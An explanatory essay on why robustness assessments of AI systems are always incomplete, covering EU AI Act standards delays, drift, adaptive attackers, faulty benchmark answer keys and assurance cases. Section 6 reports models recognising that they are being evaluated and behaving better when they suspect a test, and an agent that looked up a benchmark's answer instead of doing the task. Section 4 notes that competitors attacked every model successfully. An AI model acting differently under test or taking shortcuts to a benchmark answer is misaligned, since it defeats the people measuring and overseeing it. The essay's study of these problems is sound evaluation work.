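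The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

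The standard on robustness is far behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record from the German standards institute, shows a 2025 plan for a single document on accuracy and robustness. The committee has since made robustness a separate part, and DIN dates the start of that project to 4 August 2026. The accuracy part will not be specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The cybersecurity draft is further along. It went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists a publication date in January 2027. Outside the EU process, ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft on statistical tests of neural networks' robustness in December 2025.

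This delay led the EU to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that Cooley, a law firm, dates to 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amendment's recitals, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, attribute a heavier burden on companies than expected to delays with both standards and national authorities. The drafting of the standards has also drawn complaints about openness, and in November the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

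Finished standards may not fill the gap either. The Commission's research centre wants a small number of standards that cover all AI systems but are also prescriptive enough for particular uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. They would prefer general standards linked to detailed ones for each field, with a shared collection of tests to which companies could add. This would leave much less to guesswork, but they accept that nobody can realistically identify every risk. According to *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, an assessor can answer yes or no to whether a company has recorded its robustness tests, but has to judge from the context whether those tests cover all relevant scenarios.

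The insurer would probably have to write its own requirement even if it sold policies in the EU. The Act's list of high-risk uses, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes pricing and risk assessment only for life and health insurance. The list's entry on credit scoring exempts the detection of financial fraud. William Fry, an Irish law firm, reads the exemption as covering systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud.

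The objection is that people can specify narrow tasks well enough. Engineers did so for the collision-avoidance networks, which can give only a few pieces of advice. The fraud model can likewise return only "pay" or "investigate", so nobody needs a rule to stop it from insulting customers or leaking their addresses.

The claims agent does need such rules, although its job is just as narrow. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that creates AI benchmarks, has identified five kinds of rules to test before deployment, covering functionality, data protection, product safety, extreme dangers such as biological weapons, and psychological effects on users. Testers have to check each kind under ordinary instructions and under attack, which makes ten areas. MLCommons argues that any fairly advanced agent with a natural-language interface could in theory fail in all ten. For example, a personal finance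 assistant might design a virus on request. The consortium expects to add further concerns as they emerge. The objection therefore applies to systems with few possible outputs, but not to most systems built on language models.

### 2. There are too many possible inputs

Even for images of just 8 by 8 pixels, each either black or white, there are 2⁶⁴ possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need 585 years to test them all. Almost all of these images are meaningless static, but nobody has an exact rule for identifying the ones that could turn up in use.

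Testers can cover combinations of inputs systematically instead of trying every input. Suppose a claim form has 12 questions with five possible answers each, which gives about 244 million combinations. Fifty well-chosen claims can include every pair of answers to every two questions. If the software crashes whenever a claim is for a boat and the date is blank, one of the fifty will reveal it, but they may miss a fault that needs three particular answers. This method works well for ordinary software and short forms but poorly for image classifiers, because thousands of tiny pixel changes can together cause an error that no two or three of them would cause.

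Proof is a better way to handle the number of possible inputs because it doesn't require listing them, though Tamponi and colleagues note that formal methods rely on restrictive assumptions. The number of inputs therefore doesn't prevent a complete assessment by itself, but it does when nobody can state the right answer as a rule, as with fraud.

### 3. Use brings new conditions

Companies that run AI agents move databases, change data formats and update software tools. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want testers to repeat the same tests over time, in case reliability has declined unnoticed.

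An AI system can also change the data that its developers later collect. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce these feedback loops as far as possible. In the earlier example, 20 of the insurer's 200 frauds arrived on paper, and the model caught 4 of them along with 156 web frauds. If the insurer trains its next model on the frauds this one caught, paper forms will account for 2.5% of known fraud instead of the true 10%. The new model may be even less likely to flag paper forms, which would make the next round of data less accurate still.

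The owner can limit where the system operates and monitor it there, but such limits remove only the differences that someone foresaw. Driverless-car companies limit their cars by city, and the insurer could restrict its model to web claims for homes and bicycles. San Francisco's blackout still stopped Waymo's cars inside the company's chosen area. A trial under realistic conditions has the same weakness. The AI Act provides for "sandboxes", in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision, and each member state should have one running by August 2027. A trial there from April to June would include no winter storms.

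Monitoring can also be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the insurer checks a random 300 paid claims each month, and the model's recall drops from 80% to 60%. With the earlier mix of claims, the average number of frauds in the sample would rise from about 1.3 to 2.5. Differences of that size often occur by chance, so staff could need many months to be sure of the change. Limits and monitoring are worth using because they make surprises fewer and less harmful, but they don't let anyone assess those surprises in advance.

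### 4. The attacker moves last

The insurer has to choose a model before fraudsters start looking for its weaknesses, and they can keep looking for as long as it is in use. CAISI considers this a central difficulty in measuring the security of AI systems, because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular targets. In a competition CAISI held with Gray Swan, participants successfully attacked every model at least once.

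Frequent retesting can shorten the time a new attack goes undetected, but only if the tests include that attack. If the insurer tests once a month, an attack invented at a random moment has an average of 15 days before the next test. With daily tests, it has 12 hours. Rerunning stored attacks mainly catches old weaknesses that have returned, for example because a supplier's update undid a repair. Skilled people or automated tools have to find new attacks, and they may miss the ones a fraudster finds.

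Retesting also requires someone to keep the tools up to date. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 free tools for testing robustness. Only five were active on 21 January 2026, meaning that someone had changed the main version of the code within the past 180 days. The median time before a tool became inactive was about 3.4 years, and the estimated chance of staying active for five years was 30%. The inactive tools included CleverHans, a library of attacks that more than 6,400 GitHub users had marked as a favourite.

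A testing tool that is no longer maintained may still run well, and a company can pay for tests that don't depend on free software. But an old tool may give a reassuring result because it lacks recent attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording each tool's exact version and maintenance status alongside the results, which would help a buyer judge how far a year-old result still applies. Retesting keeps the evidence current, but no test can include attacks invented after it was run.

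### 5. The right answer may be missing or wrong

Testers need to know the right answer before they can count a failure. In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the answer key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out of their main results, but also compared the full set with the clean subset. All agents had significantly higher measured accuracy on the clean tasks. Predictability and safety improved for almost all of them, with the largest gain in calibration. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

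An extreme case shows why calibration gained the most. Suppose an agent solves all 50 tasks correctly, with 95% confidence each time, but the 24 faulty tasks are marked wrong. Its measured accuracy would be 52%, which is 43 points below its confidence, so it would look badly overconfident. On the 26 clean tasks, the gap would be only 5 points. Consistency probably changed less because a wrong answer key tends to mark the same action wrong on every run.

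τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has problems too. *Veritas* (2026) found that in 24 of the benchmark's airline tasks (not the same 24), the reference solution makes no change to the airline's database, so the automatic checker can't distinguish a correct run from an agent that does nothing. An agent that refuses an invalid refund and one that crashes at the first message would both pass.

People can check the tasks and keep the good ones, and this works to a large extent. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tests how agents deal with emotional customers. Before releasing it, its developers reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correction. As a further check, a person attempted selected tasks that every model had failed on every try, and solved them.

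But a verified subset can be too small. Even if an agent solved all 26 clean airline tasks, its true failure rate could be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence. The subset may also be unrepresentative. Testers are right to drop ambiguous tasks, since they can't score them fairly, but real airline customers still make ambiguous requests.

Some correct answers remain unknown however carefully people check. The insurer's test set contains 9,400 claims that the model passed and that are recorded as honest. If 1% of these were undiscovered frauds, the true number of frauds would be 294 instead of 200, and the model's recall would be 54% instead of 80%. A random check of 300 such claims that found no fraud would barely rule out a 1% rate. The insurer could check more claims, but its investigators may miss the same frauds again.

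### 6. A model may recognise the test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, because its training data include many descriptions of AI tests.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a ROC area of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In the same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from its automated audits. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat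 more often in some tests. This is more worrying than recognition alone because it suggests that suspecting a test improved the model's behaviour. Both results concern models more than a year old.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that was supposed to reproduce a piece of research by running its code. Instead, the agent found the result in the benchmark's public dataset and noted that the dataset was for benchmarking AI agents. This example doesn't show that the agent would behave differently with a real customer, who has no answer key to find.

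Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by using real material. The insurer could replay old customer emails or add a few invented claims to the agent's ordinary work. This is probably the best available method, but a policy number in the wrong format or a payment system that always replies instantly could still reveal the test. Testers can't easily confirm that they have succeeded, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. This problem hardly applies to the fraud model, which receives the same fields in a test as in use and has nothing to gain from telling them apart.

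### Incomplete but not worthless

All six reasons why an assessment cannot be complete apply to the claims agent, and at least four apply to the fraud model. For a collision-avoidance network, the main reason is that real flight conditions may differ from the engineers' model of them. A complete assessment might be possible for a very simple system, such as a thermostat with three settings.

An incomplete assessment can still be useful, just as inconclusive evidence is useful in judging medicines and bridges. Suppose a clean test puts an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate at which the claims agent pays out on policies that don't exist. With 500 claims a day and a limit of £1,000 per payment, the expected loss is at most about £500 a day. That figure is enough to decide whether a £50,000 safeguard against such payments is worth considering, although a new attack could make it obsolete.

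A failure found in testing proves that the system can fail, even if the testing was incomplete, unless the testers were wrong about the correct answer. If testing finds no failures, the result supports only a limited claim, which evaluators need to state precisely.

### The assurance case

Engineers in several dangerous industries use an assurance case, a written argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. The best-known form is the safety case, which the UK has required for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s. The requirement followed a fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. In an assurance case, engineers make a claim, usually divide it into smaller ones, and give the evidence for each. A good case also lists the remaining doubts, so that readers can see what would make the claim false.

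A short case for the fraud model might claim that for the next three months, on web claims above £5,000, the model will send at least 80% of frauds and at most 5% of honest claims to an investigator:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It catches at least 80% of frauds | It caught 156 of 180 web frauds in testing, or 87% (95% interval: 81% to 91%) | Staff chose web claims after seeing that the model did better on them |
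| It flags at most 5% of honest claims | It flagged 400 of 9,800, or 4.1% (3.7% to 4.5%) | This figure includes paper claims |
| The recorded outcomes are right | Investigators rechecked 300 passed claims and found no new fraud | Up to 1% of passed claims could still be undiscovered frauds |
| Fraudsters will not adapt within three months | None | Staff have not yet attacked the model |

The table is more useful than the single figure of 87% because it shows that the case isn't ready. The insurer could recheck 3,000 passed claims instead of 300. If it found no fraud, the test set would probably contain no more than about nine undiscovered frauds. Even if all nine were web claims, measured recall would be 83%, with an interval extending down to about 76%. The evidence would then support a claim of 75%, or the insurer could collect more frauds and test again.

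The claim about fraudsters needs to be tested by trying to get frauds past the model. The case could also replace "will not adapt" with something easier to control, such as a limit on how much fraudsters can take before they are caught in an audit. The case should expire if the developers retrain the model or the insurer starts accepting a new kind of claim.

The required evidence should also depend on what happens after an error. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work. In an assurance case, those minimums would be claims, each with its own evidence and doubts.

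Critics of assurance cases object that the people who write them usually want a favourable conclusion. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, about a year after its makers had finished a safety case for that type of aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the safety case full of errors and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

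A long case can also seem more convincing than it is. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. Like the requirement, the list of doubts covers only what someone thought of.

These criticisms apply most strongly to cases that the system's owner writes and approves alone. The insurer could pay a second team to argue against putting the model into use, and give that team the test data, the model and enough time to attack it. The second team will also miss things, but it has no reason to want the model approved, and it can start with the last row of the table, where the evidence column reads "None".
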